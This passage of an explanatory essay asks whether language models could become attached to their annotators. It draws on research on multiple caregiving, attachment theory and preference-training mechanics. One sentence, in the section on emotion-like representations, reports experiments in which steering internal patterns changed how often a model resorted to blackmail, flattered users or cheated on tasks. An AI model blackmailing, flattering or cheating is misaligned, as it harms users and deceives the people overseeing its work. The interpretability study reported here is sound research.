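Eight in 26 may overstate how often nursery life made children withdrawn. Adoptive parents may have preferred livelier children, leaving the withdrawn ones behind. If none of the 39 children who left would have become withdrawn had they stayed, the rate for the whole group would be eight in 65, or about 12% instead of 31%. It is equally possible that leaving kept those children from becoming withdrawn, and the nursery records don't show which explanation is right.

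The same difficulty affects the later comparisons. Jill Hodges and Tizard followed the children to the age of 16 with interviews and questionnaires, but Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)* notes that the researchers did not control what happened to each child. Adoptive and birth homes could have differed in money, stability and how much the adults wanted the child, so differences between the teenagers may not have come from their early care.

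### Five variables that change together

These settings differ in at least five ways, any of which could affect attachment: the number of caregivers, their turnover, the number of children per adult, caregivers' sensitivity to the children, and whether any one caregiver stays throughout.

| | Efe and Aka camps | Kibbutz, sleeping at home | Kibbutz, sleeping communally | London nurseries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
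| Number of caregivers | Efe: 14.2 on average; Aka: seven a day | Parents and usually two daytime caregivers | The same, plus two watchwomen at night | Dozens over several years |
| Turnover | Families move, but the rate is unknown | No weekly change at night | Night staff change every week | High |
| Children per adult | Aka: about one, since half the camp is under 15 | About three in the infants' house | About three by day; at night, two women for all children under 12 | Group care, day and night |
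| Sensitivity | Aka: quick response to crying | Good by day, with parents nearby at night | Good by day, probably poor at night | Unclear |
| Who stays | Mother | Parents | Parents, but not at night | No parent; staff come and go |
| Attachment | Aka: several people, mainly the mother | 80% secure | 48% secure | Eight of 26 attached to nobody in particular at four |

The number of caregivers is the easiest factor to separate from the others. The home-sleeping infants shared two daytime caregivers with five other infants for most of the week, and four in five of them were secure. Having several caregivers is therefore not enough to make most infants insecure. The result applies to a few familiar adults and can't be extended to dozens.

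The effect of turnover is much harder to isolate. Infants who slept in a kibbutz children's house got a new watchwoman each week, but they also spent the night apart from their mothers and shared two women with all the other children. A kibbutz that kept the same two watchwomen for years would have helped separate these factors, but Sagi and colleagues had none to study. If its infants had been as secure as those who slept at home, the weekly change would be the likely cause of the other communal sleepers' insecurity. If they had been as insecure as the other communal sleepers, the mother's absence or the shortage of adults would be a more likely cause.

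Turnover also lowers caregivers' sensitivity. A woman on her first night with a baby often can't tell a hungry cry from a frightened one, though she probably could after six months with him. Researchers who compared only equally sensitive caregivers would therefore miss part of the harm that turnover does. Having more children per adult also lowers sensitivity, because even a skilled caregiver will be slow to reach the fifth crying child.

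Two children with the same high turnover of caregivers can also differ in whether they keep the person they would run to when hurt. If each has ten caregivers and loses nine in a year, one may keep her mother while the other keeps only a cleaner who sometimes feeds him. The insecure kibbutz infants had parents who stayed and the nursery children did not, which may be why some nursery children had no particular attachment. But the two groups also differed in age, country and how researchers assessed them, so this explanation is only plausible.

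Selection affects the forager studies as well. About 20% of Aka infants died in their first year, so samples of older infants may leave out some of those who had the poorest care. A baby's temperament could also affect how much care it gets, since people may be more willing to hold a calm baby than one who screams. If Efe infants with more helpers were calmer, observation alone could not show whether the helpers were the reason. Finding out would require changing the care of some children and not others.

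## Trials that changed children's care, and measures of its predictability

Researchers in Romania and Russia have changed the care of some institutionalised children but not others. These studies give better evidence of cause and effect than observation does, though most changed several things at once. Other researchers measure how predictable a mother's behaviour is from one moment to the next. Their measure works for any sequence of events, so it can also describe the care of a child with several caregivers.

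### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001. *Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) describes it as the largest long-term study of institutionalised children under two. The researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The parents of the remaining 136 had abandoned them at birth or soon after.

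The researchers wrote the children's identifiers on slips of paper and drew them from a hat, keeping siblings together. Half the children went to foster families, and the other half received "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had very little foster care, so the researchers advertised for foster parents and selected 56 families. Social workers supported these families and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child, according to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023). *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* (Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2015) reports that the institutions had about 12 children per caregiver.

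The Bucharest trial drew lots to decide which children left the institutions for foster care, so foster parents had no influence over the choice. This avoided the selection problem of the London nursery research.

*Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* (Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues, 2010) used a version of the Strange Situation adapted for preschoolers to compare the two groups at age three and a half, along with children who had never lived in an institution. Medical Xpress' *Early foster care boosts quality of institutionalized children's ties to caregivers* (2010) reports that the fostered children had better attachments to their caregivers, and that those not placed with the project's foster families were more likely to show abnormal patterns.

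The 2023 analysis combined 7,088 scores from follow-ups between the ages of two and a half and 18. Differences between the groups are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary. Fostered children scored 0.61 lower on symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks or accepts comfort from anyone, and 0.39 higher on IQ. Foster care had no clear effect on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

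Caregivers reported the attachment symptoms, and foster parents may describe a child more favourably than institution staff do, which could exaggerate the benefit. But the groups also became more alike over time, because all but 13 of the children assigned to usual care had moved to families by age 18. The researchers still counted the children who moved in the usual-care group, which probably makes family care look less effective than it was.

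The trial shows that moving to one of these foster families helped. It can't show which part of the move mattered, because a foster child gained several things at once:

- fewer caregivers, who changed less often
- much more attention from each adult
- foster parents with professional support, who were probably more sensitive to the child
- an ordinary home

The results would look the same if all of the benefit came from extra attention and none from lower turnover. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports an analysis in which caregiving quality helped explain the fostered children's better everyday functioning. This favours sensitivity and attention as the explanation. However, the researchers randomised where children lived, not how well caregivers treated them, so children who were easier to look after may have received better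 care.

The size of the benefit also depends on how bad the institution was. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis cite a study in five poorer countries that compared orphaned and abandoned children in institutions with those cared for in the community. It found no differences in health, growth, or emotional and cognitive functioning. The Bucharest result is therefore weak evidence about institutions in general, and even weaker evidence about having many caregivers.

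### Friendliness towards strangers

Some institutionalised children approach strangers without wariness and may wander off with them. Psychologists call this indiscriminate friendliness or, when severe enough for a diagnosis, disinhibited social engagement disorder.

*Assessment of attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* describes one version of a test called "Stranger at the Door". The caregiver and child answer the door to a woman the child has never seen. She gives her name, holds out her hand and asks the child to come with her. The researchers have told the caregiver not to give the child any signals. If the child goes with the stranger, the two of them walk about 50 metres from the house and come back. Observers note whether the child looked back at the caregiver, clung to her or seemed anxious, and how the child behaved with the stranger outside.

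In Bucharest, foster care reduced symptoms of overfriendliness by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for symptoms of reactive attachment disorder. The overfriendliness also faded more slowly, according to *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*. This may be because a withdrawn child mainly needs someone to turn to, which a foster mother provides, while an overfriendly child may also have to learn that most other adults are not like her.

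It is less clear whether indiscriminate friendliness ever goes away. The English and Romanian Adoptees Study followed children whom British families adopted from Romanian institutions after the communist regime fell in 1989. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that those who had spent more than six months in an institution had lasting difficulties, including indiscriminate friendliness that persisted into adulthood. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* cites a more recent study in which these symptoms also tended to decline after children moved to families.

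Help after adoption may also matter. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that adoptees who received psychological therapy or special educational support improved more, even after accounting for their time in an institution. This help was not randomly assigned, but children with worse problems were probably more likely to receive it, which would tend to hide a benefit.

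A child who is friendly to strangers may still be attached to a caregiver. A boy may go to his foster mother whenever he is hurt and still leave the house with a stranger, so researchers have to test for attachment separately from friendliness. Likewise, a chatbot's warmth to every user doesn't by itself show that it is unattached.

### Age at placement and later moves

The fostered children in Bucharest joined their new families at 7 to 33 months old. Those who moved earlier had higher IQs on average across the follow-ups. They also had fewer psychological symptoms in early childhood, but not at eight or sixteen. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that overfriendly behaviour fell more in children who were placed earlier.

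These findings do not establish that help comes too late after a certain age. Nearly all the children had entered an institution around birth, so a child who left at 30 months had also spent about three times as long there as one who left at 10 months. Either the child's age or the accumulated neglect could explain the difference. Every child in the foster group moved before age three, so the fading of the effect by adolescence does not mean that a move at ten would have worked as well.

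The study of Romanian adoptees suggests a sharper boundary. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while problems rose abruptly among those who stayed longer. Selection is unlikely to explain this, because the children entered very early and almost none left before the regime fell. The Bucharest trial cannot test the six-month boundary because the youngest child in its foster group was nearly seven months old at placement.

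Of the 65 fostered children with follow-up data, 37 (57%) were no longer with their original foster family by the last assessment, at ages 16 to 18. In adolescence, those who had stayed had better cognitive and physical outcomes and fewer psychological symptoms than those who had moved. There was no clear difference at earlier ages.

This is the Bucharest project's most direct evidence on caregiver turnover, but the trial did not randomise turnover. The children who moved had resembled the others in IQ, growth and symptoms at the start. Some may have become harder to look after, and families may have given them up for that reason, in which case the children's problems would have caused some of the turnover.

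### Changing the institution

Before the Bucharest trial began, Anna Smyke, Alina Dumitrescu and Charles Zeanah studied a Romanian institution where a pilot unit had reduced the number of adults looking after each child, which made care more stable. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis report that children in a standard unit had significantly higher rates of reactive attachment disorder than children in the pilot unit or children who had never lived in an institution.

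A unit can reduce the number of adults who care for each child without cutting staff. Suppose it has 30 children and ten caregivers. If all ten look after everyone, each child has ten caregivers. If the unit splits into two groups, each with 15 children and five caregivers, each child has five, and there are still three children per caregiver.

The pilot unit comes closer than foster care to isolating the effects of the number and turnover of caregivers, because the children still lived in an institution and depended on paid staff. But the caregivers' sensitivity probably rose too, since turnover tends to lower it. If managers chose which children entered the pilot unit, the groups could also have differed from the start.

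Smyke's team also found that children whom a caregiver described as her favourite had lower rates of attachment disorders. One adult's special interest may protect a child even when many others come and go. It is just as possible that caregivers preferred the children who already responded to them.

Zeanah's 2005 study in Bucharest also found that children in institutions who received better care were more likely to have formed an attachment, and that their attachments were better organised. Researchers need to measure whether a child has formed an attachment separately from how organised it is, because the Strange Situation assumes that the adult in the room matters to the child. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis relay a warning that observers may mistake a child with no attachment for one with a disorganised attachment.

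The St. Petersburg–USA Orphanage Intervention Study tried to separate the effects of training from those of staffing. In one condition, staff learned to respond more warmly and sensitively to children. In another, staff received the same training, and the orphanage also made groups smaller and changed children's caregivers less often. A third condition left care as it was. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis report that the programme as a whole improved many areas of children's development, including their attachments and their relationships with caregivers.

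Comparing the two training conditions shows what the staffing changes added. But no condition had staffing changes without training, so the study can't show whether steadier caregivers would help if nobody trained them. The staffing changes also combined steadier caregivers with smaller groups, and a child in a smaller group gets more attention even if her caregivers change as often as before.

Martins, Porto and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children*, classify the Russian studies as cohort, quasi-experimental or non-randomised, so other differences between the orphanages could have affected the results. Martins and colleagues found benefits for children's development across 17 studies from several countries, but could not identify which parts of the programmes mattered most.

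Several follow-ups in their review concern turnover. In one, children moved to new age groups, with new rooms and new caregivers. These moves could harm the children, but sensitive care reduced the harm. According to another, staff turnover can undo the programme itself, because untrained caregivers replace the trained ones who leave. Part of the damage from turnover in these orphanages therefore seems to have come through the quality of care, which managers could partly protect.

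### How researchers measure unpredictable care

Even a mother who stays for years can be unpredictable from one moment to the next. *Early life exposure to unpredictable parental sensory signals shapes cognitive development* (Davis, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) measures this with ten-minute videos of mothers playing with their infants. Coders record three kinds of signal: speech or laughter, touch, and showing the child a toy while the child looks at it. At any moment a mother may be giving none, some or all of these signals, which makes eight possible combinations.

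The researchers then count how often each combination follows each of the others. One mother who was talking and touching at the same time went on to touch alone in 79% of cases. If the researchers have such percentages for every combination, they can calculate the entropy rate, which measures how uncertain the next combination remains when one knows the current one:

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is how often combination i occurs in the sequence, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that combination j follows it. The rate is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If each combination always led to the same next one, the rate would be 0.

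*Unpredictable maternal sensory signals in caregiving behavior* (Holmberg, Kataja and colleagues, 2022) gives the maximum entropy rate as 2.807 bits (log₂ 7), which a mother would reach if she always switched at random among the seven other combinations of signals. The 133 Finnish mothers in the study scored between 0.41 and 1.35, so even the least predictable was far from random. The rate was unrelated to how often a mother switched between combinations, so a lively mother was not necessarily harder to predict than a quiet one.

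Children with less predictable mothers tend to do somewhat worse on certain tests. In a sample of 71 American children, Davis and colleagues found that those whose mothers behaved less predictably during their infancy, as measured by entropy rate, made more errors on a memory test at age six and a half. Entropy rate had a correlation of −0.32 with accuracy, so unpredictability could account for about 10% of the variation between children. The link was weaker but remained after the researchers allowed for social background and maternal sensitivity.

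Holmberg and colleagues studied effortful control, the ability to direct one's attention and behaviour. At age five, boys scored slightly worse if their mothers had been less predictable when the boys were eight months old, but girls showed no such difference. The mothers rated their own children, so the mothers' habits may have affected the scores.

Takio, Peura and colleagues (2026), in *Unpredictable maternal signals and developmental profiles of child executive function*, followed the question to age five in a larger group from the same Finnish project. Executive function is the set of skills, such as working memory and self-restraint, that people use to pursue a goal. The researchers tested these skills and filmed the mothers at eight months, two and a half years and five years. They then sorted 830 children into three groups by their results:

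| Group | Share of children | Mother's average entropy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a better score on a working-memory task at five | 29.8% | 0.90 |
| Average, with a lower score on that task | 56.0% | 0.94 |
| Below average throughout | 14.2% | 0.94 |

Takio and colleagues conclude that predictable care goes with better executive function. The difference of 0.04 bits is large by the usual statistical standard because the mothers' estimated average rates varied little, and it remained after the researchers allowed for maternal sensitivity. But the children with the weakest executive function had mothers who were no less predictable than those of the large middle group. If unpredictability damaged executive function in general, these mothers should have had the highest rate. The result is better evidence of a link between predictable care and performance on one working-memory task,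 which fits the memory findings of Davis and colleagues.

Entropy scores were also missing for 78.5% of the sample at the 8-month visit, mainly because the researchers added the filming late, and for about half at the later visits.

None of the studies of children can rule out other explanations. Executive function is partly heritable, so a mother who finds it hard to stay on one activity may pass this tendency on genetically. A child with a short attention span may also make his mother switch more erratically between talking and showing toys. Takio and colleagues also note that unpredictable surroundings may shape some abilities without making all of them worse.

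Animal experiments address the genetic explanation. As Holmberg and colleagues describe, researchers make a mouse or rat mother's care erratic by giving her too little bedding. They also swap pups between mothers, so that pups don't inherit their genes from the mother that raises them. Pups with erratic mothers later do worse on memory tests and show less interest in rewards. Davis and colleagues add that rats raised this way have fewer connections between cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

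These experiments show that scarce bedding causes harm, most likely through the mother's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that unpredictable care is the cause, because a mother short of bedding may also be stressed or rough. The evidence from monkeys is weak so far. Among 12 young rhesus monkeys with ordinary mothers, unpredictable care was associated with poorer working memory, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

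### Two caregivers with opposite rules

All these studies followed one mother at a time, so they did not measure what happens when caregivers change. But the calculation does not depend on who is acting, and a simple case shows how it applies to multiple caregiving.

Suppose a girl asks for a biscuit every afternoon. Her grandmother always says yes, and her father always says no. Over a month, each of them looks after her on half of the afternoons. Someone who picks an afternoon at random, without knowing what happened the day before, faces one bit of uncertainty about the answer:

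−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1

If the two adults strictly alternate, the answers alternate between yes and no, so yesterday's answer determines today's and the entropy rate is 0. If they toss a coin each day to decide who comes, yesterday's answer gives no information about today's and the rate is 1 bit. The adults, their rules and the number of biscuits are the same in both cases.

| Who comes | Uncertainty of one answer taken alone | Entropy rate |
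|---|---|---|
| The two strictly alternate | 1 bit | 0 |
| They switch nine days in ten, at random | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| A coin toss decides each day | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each comes for two days in turn | 1 bit | 0 |

The last row also shows a weakness in how researchers estimate the rate. The girl can predict every answer if she remembers the previous two days. But the method used with mothers and infants uses only the previous step, and after a yes, the next answer is equally often yes or no. The method would therefore give a rate of 1 bit, and it could make a caregiver who follows a longer routine look erratic.

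Ten caregivers can be perfectly predictable in this sense if they follow a fixed rota and each keeps to one rule. A single father who tosses a coin before every answer has an entropy rate of 1 bit per answer. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good care. In the kibbutz children's houses, the night staff changed on a regular weekly schedule, but the person who came to a crying infant was still someone she hardly knew.

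Recognising the caregiver also reduces the uncertainty. Even when a coin toss decides who comes, the girl knows what the answer will be as soon as she sees her grandmother at the door. If she received only unsigned notes saying yes or no, much like preference data without annotator codes, she would still have the full bit of uncertainty each afternoon.

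## What an attachment system needs, and what model training lacks

A girl who recognises her grandmother can predict her answer about biscuits, and can also come to want that particular grandmother when frightened. Whether a language model could become attached to an annotator or a developer in this way depends on what attachment requires, which psychologists have described in some detail.

### A system that regulates distance

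In *Attachment and Loss* (1969), the British psychiatrist John Bowlby describes attachment as the work of a control system, a mechanism that measures some quantity and acts to keep it within limits. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. In a toddler, the quantity is roughly the distance to the mother. If she gets too far away, the child cries, calls or runs after her, and stops once she is close enough. In one study Bowlby cites, nearly all the children stayed within 200 feet of their mothers and turned back at that distance.

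A thermostat has a fixed target, but how close a child wants to be to his mother changes through the day. Petters (2019), in *The Attachment Control System and Computational Modeling*, explains that Bowlby considered a plain thermostat too static to represent even simple instinctive behaviour, and showed how a second control system could set the target of the first. A toddler wants his mother closer when he is tired, in pain, hungry, cold or ill, or after a loud noise or a rebuff from another child. When he is rested, he may be content to hear her in the next room. When he is badly frightened, only physical contact will satisfy him.

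In attachment, closeness to the caregiver matters more than the behaviour that achieves it. A baby cries and a three-year-old runs, but both end up near their mother. Older children can keep in touch through letters, photographs and telephone calls, as long as their need is not too strong. So having no body and dealing only in text does not rule out attachment for a language model.

Exploration works against attachment. New things attract a child and familiar ones lose their appeal, so curiosity keeps drawing him away from his mother. The two systems alternate. He may wander off to look at a puddle, then run back when a dog barks.

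Bowlby rejected an earlier psychological theory that babies love their mothers because their mothers feed them. Similar reasoning would suggest that a model becomes attached to whoever rewards it in preference training. He rejected the theory mainly because of experiments on animals. Harry Harlow gave eight infant monkeys two dummy mothers each, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four monkeys got milk from the wire dummy and four from the cloth one, but both groups spent about 15 hours a day clinging to the cloth dummy and no more than an hour or two on the wire one. Other monkeys, raised with only a wire dummy that fed them, did not go to it when frightened.

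Punishment did not prevent attachment either. For several weeks, one researcher punished a group of puppies every time they tried to follow him. Soon after he stopped, they no longer ran away from him, and they spent more time with him than puppies he had always petted. A lamb that had lived beside a working television for nine weeks went looking for the set after researchers removed it.

Bowlby admitted that the evidence on humans is less conclusive. In a study of 60 Scottish infants, a fifth of the people they were most attached to took no part in their feeding, washing or other physical care. The infants tended to choose people who responded quickly and interacted with them intensely. Some learning theorists replied that attention is itself a reward. Bowlby did not think this contradicted his view, but he thought it neglected the strong tendencies a baby is born with.

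In these animals, food was neither necessary for attachment nor enough to produce it. The lamb already had a tendency to attach itself to something, and it attached itself to the television because that was what it had. Developers do not build such a tendency into preference training, and there is no obvious reason for rewards alone to create one. But large models do sometimes develop abilities that nobody planned, so it is worth checking for each sign of attachment separately.

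### Six tests

In *Attachments Beyond Infancy*, Mary Ainsworth defines an affectional bond as a fairly long-lasting tie to someone who is "important as a unique individual" and whom nobody else can fully replace. A person with such a bond wants to be near the other, is distressed by unexplained separation and would grieve their permanent loss. Attachment also involves looking to the other for security and comfort, and using them as a base from which to do other things. Ainsworth counts the search for comfort as part of attachment even when it fails, because not all attachments are secure.

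Her definition and Bowlby's control system together suggest six tests:

| Test | What a child does |
|---|---|
| Telling individuals apart | By six months, usually distinguishes the mother from other people and follows her by sight and sound |
| Preferring one or a few people under stress | Usually turns to a particular person when tired, hungry or ill |
| An inner state that closeness regulates | Becomes alarmed, then calms down on reaching that person |
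| A response to separation | Protests, follows or searches when that person leaves |
| Freer exploration when the figure is near | Plays with new toys while that person is there, and less once they have gone |
| Lasting expectations of that person | Expects, from experience, that this person will come when called, or won't |

Ainsworth (1979) describes how the Strange Situation brings out several of these at once. Securely attached one-year-olds explore while their mother is in the room, explore less once she has left, and seek her out when she returns.

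The test of preference under stress requires more than one person to choose from. In an experiment that Bowlby cites, girls aged three and a half to four and a half stayed closer to an adult when alarmed, whether the adult was their mother or a stranger. Someone who saw the girls only with strangers might have concluded that they were attached to those strangers.

A child can have several attachment figures. By 18 months, only 13% of the Scottish infants were attached to just one person. But children don't usually spread their attachment evenly, even when many adults look after them. Bowlby recounts the case of Bridget, a two-year-old in a wartime residential nursery, who greeted one nurse with "My Jean, my Jean" after an illness had kept the nurse away for a few days. When another child also claimed Jean, Bridget objected and explained which nurse belonged to whom. If a model had an attachment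 system, we would expect particular annotators to matter more to it than others who gave the same feedback.

The six tests don't require anyone to know what the child feels, and a machine that passed them all might feel nothing. The tests also exclude some kinds of affection. Ainsworth notes that a mother's bond to her baby is not usually considered an attachment, because she does not look to the baby for her own security. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that was concerned about its users would not necessarily be attached to them.

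### One label's path into the weights

Suppose an annotator called Amina compares two outputs. The training record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I get candle wax out of a carpet? |
| Output A | Harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, then iron over brown paper. |
| Output B | Carpets vary, so it is safest to call a professional cleaner. |
| Label | A is better |

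The company may also store a code for Amina, if only so that it can pay her. But a standard reward model does not receive this code. Its score, r(prompt, output), depends only on the prompt and one output. To train it, developers calculate how badly its scores fit Amina's choice, a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(prompt, A) − r(prompt, B))

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which turns the difference between the scores into a probability that A wins. Say the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.6, so the predicted probability that A wins is about 65% and the loss is about 0.44. Because Amina chose A, training adjusts the reward model's weights to widen the gap, with a strength proportional to the remaining 35%. If the reward model had already given A a 99% chance, her choice would have changed the weights very little.

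If Amina's colleague Ben had chosen A, every number would be the same, because the formula contains no term for the annotator. The procedure then averages the adjustment with those from other comparisons and changes the weights once for the whole batch, so even a record that included Amina's name would not produce a separate change.

The language model is a step further from Amina. In reinforcement learning, it might write an answer about red wine on a sofa, and the reward model might score the answer 1.3. Training uses that score, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version, to make similar answers more or less likely. Amina's opinion about candle wax slightly affected the score, along with thousands of other opinions. Direct Preference Optimization has no separate reward model, but its standard form uses the same four fields, so it also leaves Amina out.

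Her identity could enter the data in one way, through her writing. In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers wrote their own messages to the model and then chose between its replies, so the record of an annotator's choice also contained her spelling, interests and tone. A reward model could learn that people who write like Amina prefer short answers. This would be a weak way of telling individuals apart, since anyone who wrote similarly would be mistaken for her, and her own writing might not match on a day when she typed in a hurry.

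### Applying the other tests

Without such clues, ordinary preference training can't distinguish one annotator from another. The other tests are then very hard to pass, because each concerns a particular person. They are still worth applying separately, since some parts of training look a little like attachment.

Low scores are the nearest thing to stress in preference training. A frightened toddler can run to his father, but a model that gets a low score can't seek out one annotator over another. The score only makes similar answers less likely. The company decides who judges which outputs, and the annotators may have gone home by the time the reward model scores a new answer.

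Training, like a thermostat, measures an error and corrects it. The penalty for drifting regulates the distance between the language model and its own earlier version, so nobody's presence can reduce that distance. A child's attachment system is part of the child and keeps working wherever she goes, whereas the measuring and correcting in training happen in a separate program that developers stop running when they have finished.

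A toddler may well cry at separation from his mother even if she leaves him with an equally kind and skilful nanny. According to Bowlby, he will probably cry harder if she bustles out than if she slips away quietly, so he is responding to the departure itself. A standard training record contains nothing that marks a departure. If the replacements for the annotators xAI laid off made different choices, a model trained on the new data would behave differently, but it would also do so if the original annotators had stayed and changed their minds.

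Reinforcement learning involves exploration too, because the language model has to produce varied answers before training can favour the better ones. Developers control the variety partly with a setting called temperature, which makes the choice of each word more or less random. They don't adjust it according to which annotator is at work. Exploration in Harlow's monkeys, by contrast, depended on the presence of a particular object, their cloth dummy. When the dummy was with them in a strange room, they played with the toys and went back to it from time to time. Without it, they threw themselves on the floor and screamed.

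Of the things an attachment system needs, training comes closest to supplying lasting expectations. A reward model retains estimates of what annotators like after they have left, so one could compare it to an internal working model, though its estimates describe the annotators as a group. The language model may also have learned about named individuals in pretraining, such as Amanda Askell, who appears in plenty of public text about Claude. But such expectations don't show a caregiving relationship, since a boy can form expectations of a footballer just by reading about him.

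### Systems that recognise people

Some experimental reward models receive a code identifying the annotator. They calculate r(prompt, output, annotator), so the same answer might score 1.3 for Amina and 0.2 for Ben. Such a model can distinguish the two annotators and predict each one's preferences separately. To train a language model, developers usually still have to reduce these scores to one number, either by averaging them or by choosing whose preferences to follow. The language model then receives no more information about Amina than it would from a reward model without annotator codes.

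They could also give the language model the code. It might then learn to write short answers for Amina and cautious ones for Ben, much as a child learns what her grandmother will let her do. This recognition would be useful, but it still wouldn't be attachment. A child may also recognize the postman and the baker, and behave differently with each, without wanting either of them to comfort her when she falls over.

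Chatbots that remember their users raise a similar question. They usually save notes from earlier conversations and put the relevant ones into the prompt. If a user called Leila mentions her dog in March, the chatbot may ask about him by name in June. As long as the notes are kept, the system distinguishes her from other users and has something like expectations of her.

But Leila is not raising the model. Her conversation doesn't normally change the weights during the chat, and most of the people who shaped the model's character never appear in its notes. The roles of user and trainer overlap somewhat, because companies can use conversations and ratings from users to train later models. But if Leila's rating becomes training data, it reaches the weights by much the same route as Amina's label, normally without her name. If she never comes back, her notes stay in storage and the chatbot usually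 does nothing about her absence.

### Emotion-like representations

A finding from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, bears on the test of an inner state. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded the activity inside the model as it processed them. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion.

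These patterns respond to meaning. When a prompt stated how much of the painkiller Tylenol someone had just taken, changing only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, changed the patterns' activity. The patterns also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Artificially adding the "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Other experiments changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or cheated on tasks.

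So models could have internal states that resemble emotions and affect behaviour, as fear does in a child. But attachment also needs closeness to a particular person to regulate such a state, and these experiments did not look for that. When a user writes that someone is breaking into her flat, the "afraid" pattern becomes more active, but this could be just because the conversation is about a frightening event. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They did not find a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can keep track of one by referring back to earlier text. They also stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything.

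*How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, is similarly cautious, calling it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those of biological brains.

The method could help test for attachment, though. A researcher could give a chatbot a long history with one user and none with another, put it in an alarming situation and have both users send the same reassuring message. If the "afraid" pattern faded more after the familiar user's message, that would be the first sign, but not proof, that closeness to a person regulates something inside the model. Models learn from novels in which old friends are more comforting than strangers, so the researcher would have to check whether the same thing happened when the chatbot was only writing a story in which an old friend and a stranger reassure someone.

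### Forgetting one's upbringing

A model can't recall Amina or the afternoon she compared its answers, but adults can't recall being babies either. Someone who remembers nothing before the age of three may have formed expectations in those years that still affect whom she trusts. Training likewise changes a model's weights without leaving it a memory of the event. Lack of memory therefore doesn't show that a model's early treatment was unimportant, or that it never had an attachment.

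It doesn't show that the model did have one, either. The infant and the model differ in what an observer could have seen at the time. A ten-month-old will forget her father's trip to the shops, but on the day she recognised him, cried when he left and stopped crying in his arms. A researcher could have filmed all of this. A developer who recorded every number in a preference-training run would find scores, losses and changes to weights, but nothing that rose when Amina went home and fell when she came back.

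### What would change the answer

One possibility is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it is used. An assistant that a family used for two years could learn to recognise each person's voice and learn from their corrections every day. It would then have lasting expectations of each person. It might even do worse when the father goes away, because so much of what it had learned depended on him.

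To find out whether the assistant was attached to the father, researchers could have someone else take his place and correct it in exactly the same way. If its performance recovered at once, it had needed only the corrections. If it kept trying to contact him, became more cautious with new tasks and returned to normal only when he came home, the evidence for attachment would be much stronger.

Continual learning alone probably wouldn't produce that result. The lamb needed only to see and hear its television, but it had inherited a tendency to stay near a companion. An assistant without that tendency could spend ten years with the family and learn only to predict them very well.

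Designers might therefore have to build the tendency in. The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Asterisk). His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less blank and learns from experience. A steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives that the genes specify. Byrnes believes some of these drives give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice. Attachment to a caregiver would presumably have a similar origin.

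Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats these drives as a possible starting point for making a future brain-like AI safe. No such AI exists yet, and Byrnes distinguishes it from today's language models. If someone built one with the right drives, it could plausibly pass all six tests. Petters and others have already programmed simple versions of the control system, in which simulated infants switch between exploring and returning to a carer.

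Byrnes does not think a good upbringing could replace the drives. In *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he calls it tempting but mistaken to think that an advanced AI would be safe if a loving human family raised it. A family's love can shape a child partly because the child was born ready to respond to it. On this view, recruiting kinder annotators or keeping them longer would not make up for a missing drive.

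Building the drive would be difficult because the steering subsystem has to react to people whom the learning subsystem has only just learned to recognise. Genes can't encode what one particular mother looks like. Ducklings evolved a crude solution, which is to follow the first moving thing they see after hatching. This works well on a pond, where that is usually a duck, but in the laboratory ducklings have become attached to a rubber balloon and a cardboard box. A machine with an equally crude rule could make the same kind of mistake.

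## How training combines feedback from people who disagree

Annotators often disagree, but a reward model gives each answer only one score, so developers have to combine the conflicting judgments. The usual method can give the top score to one answer even when most annotators prefer another to it.

### From choices to scores

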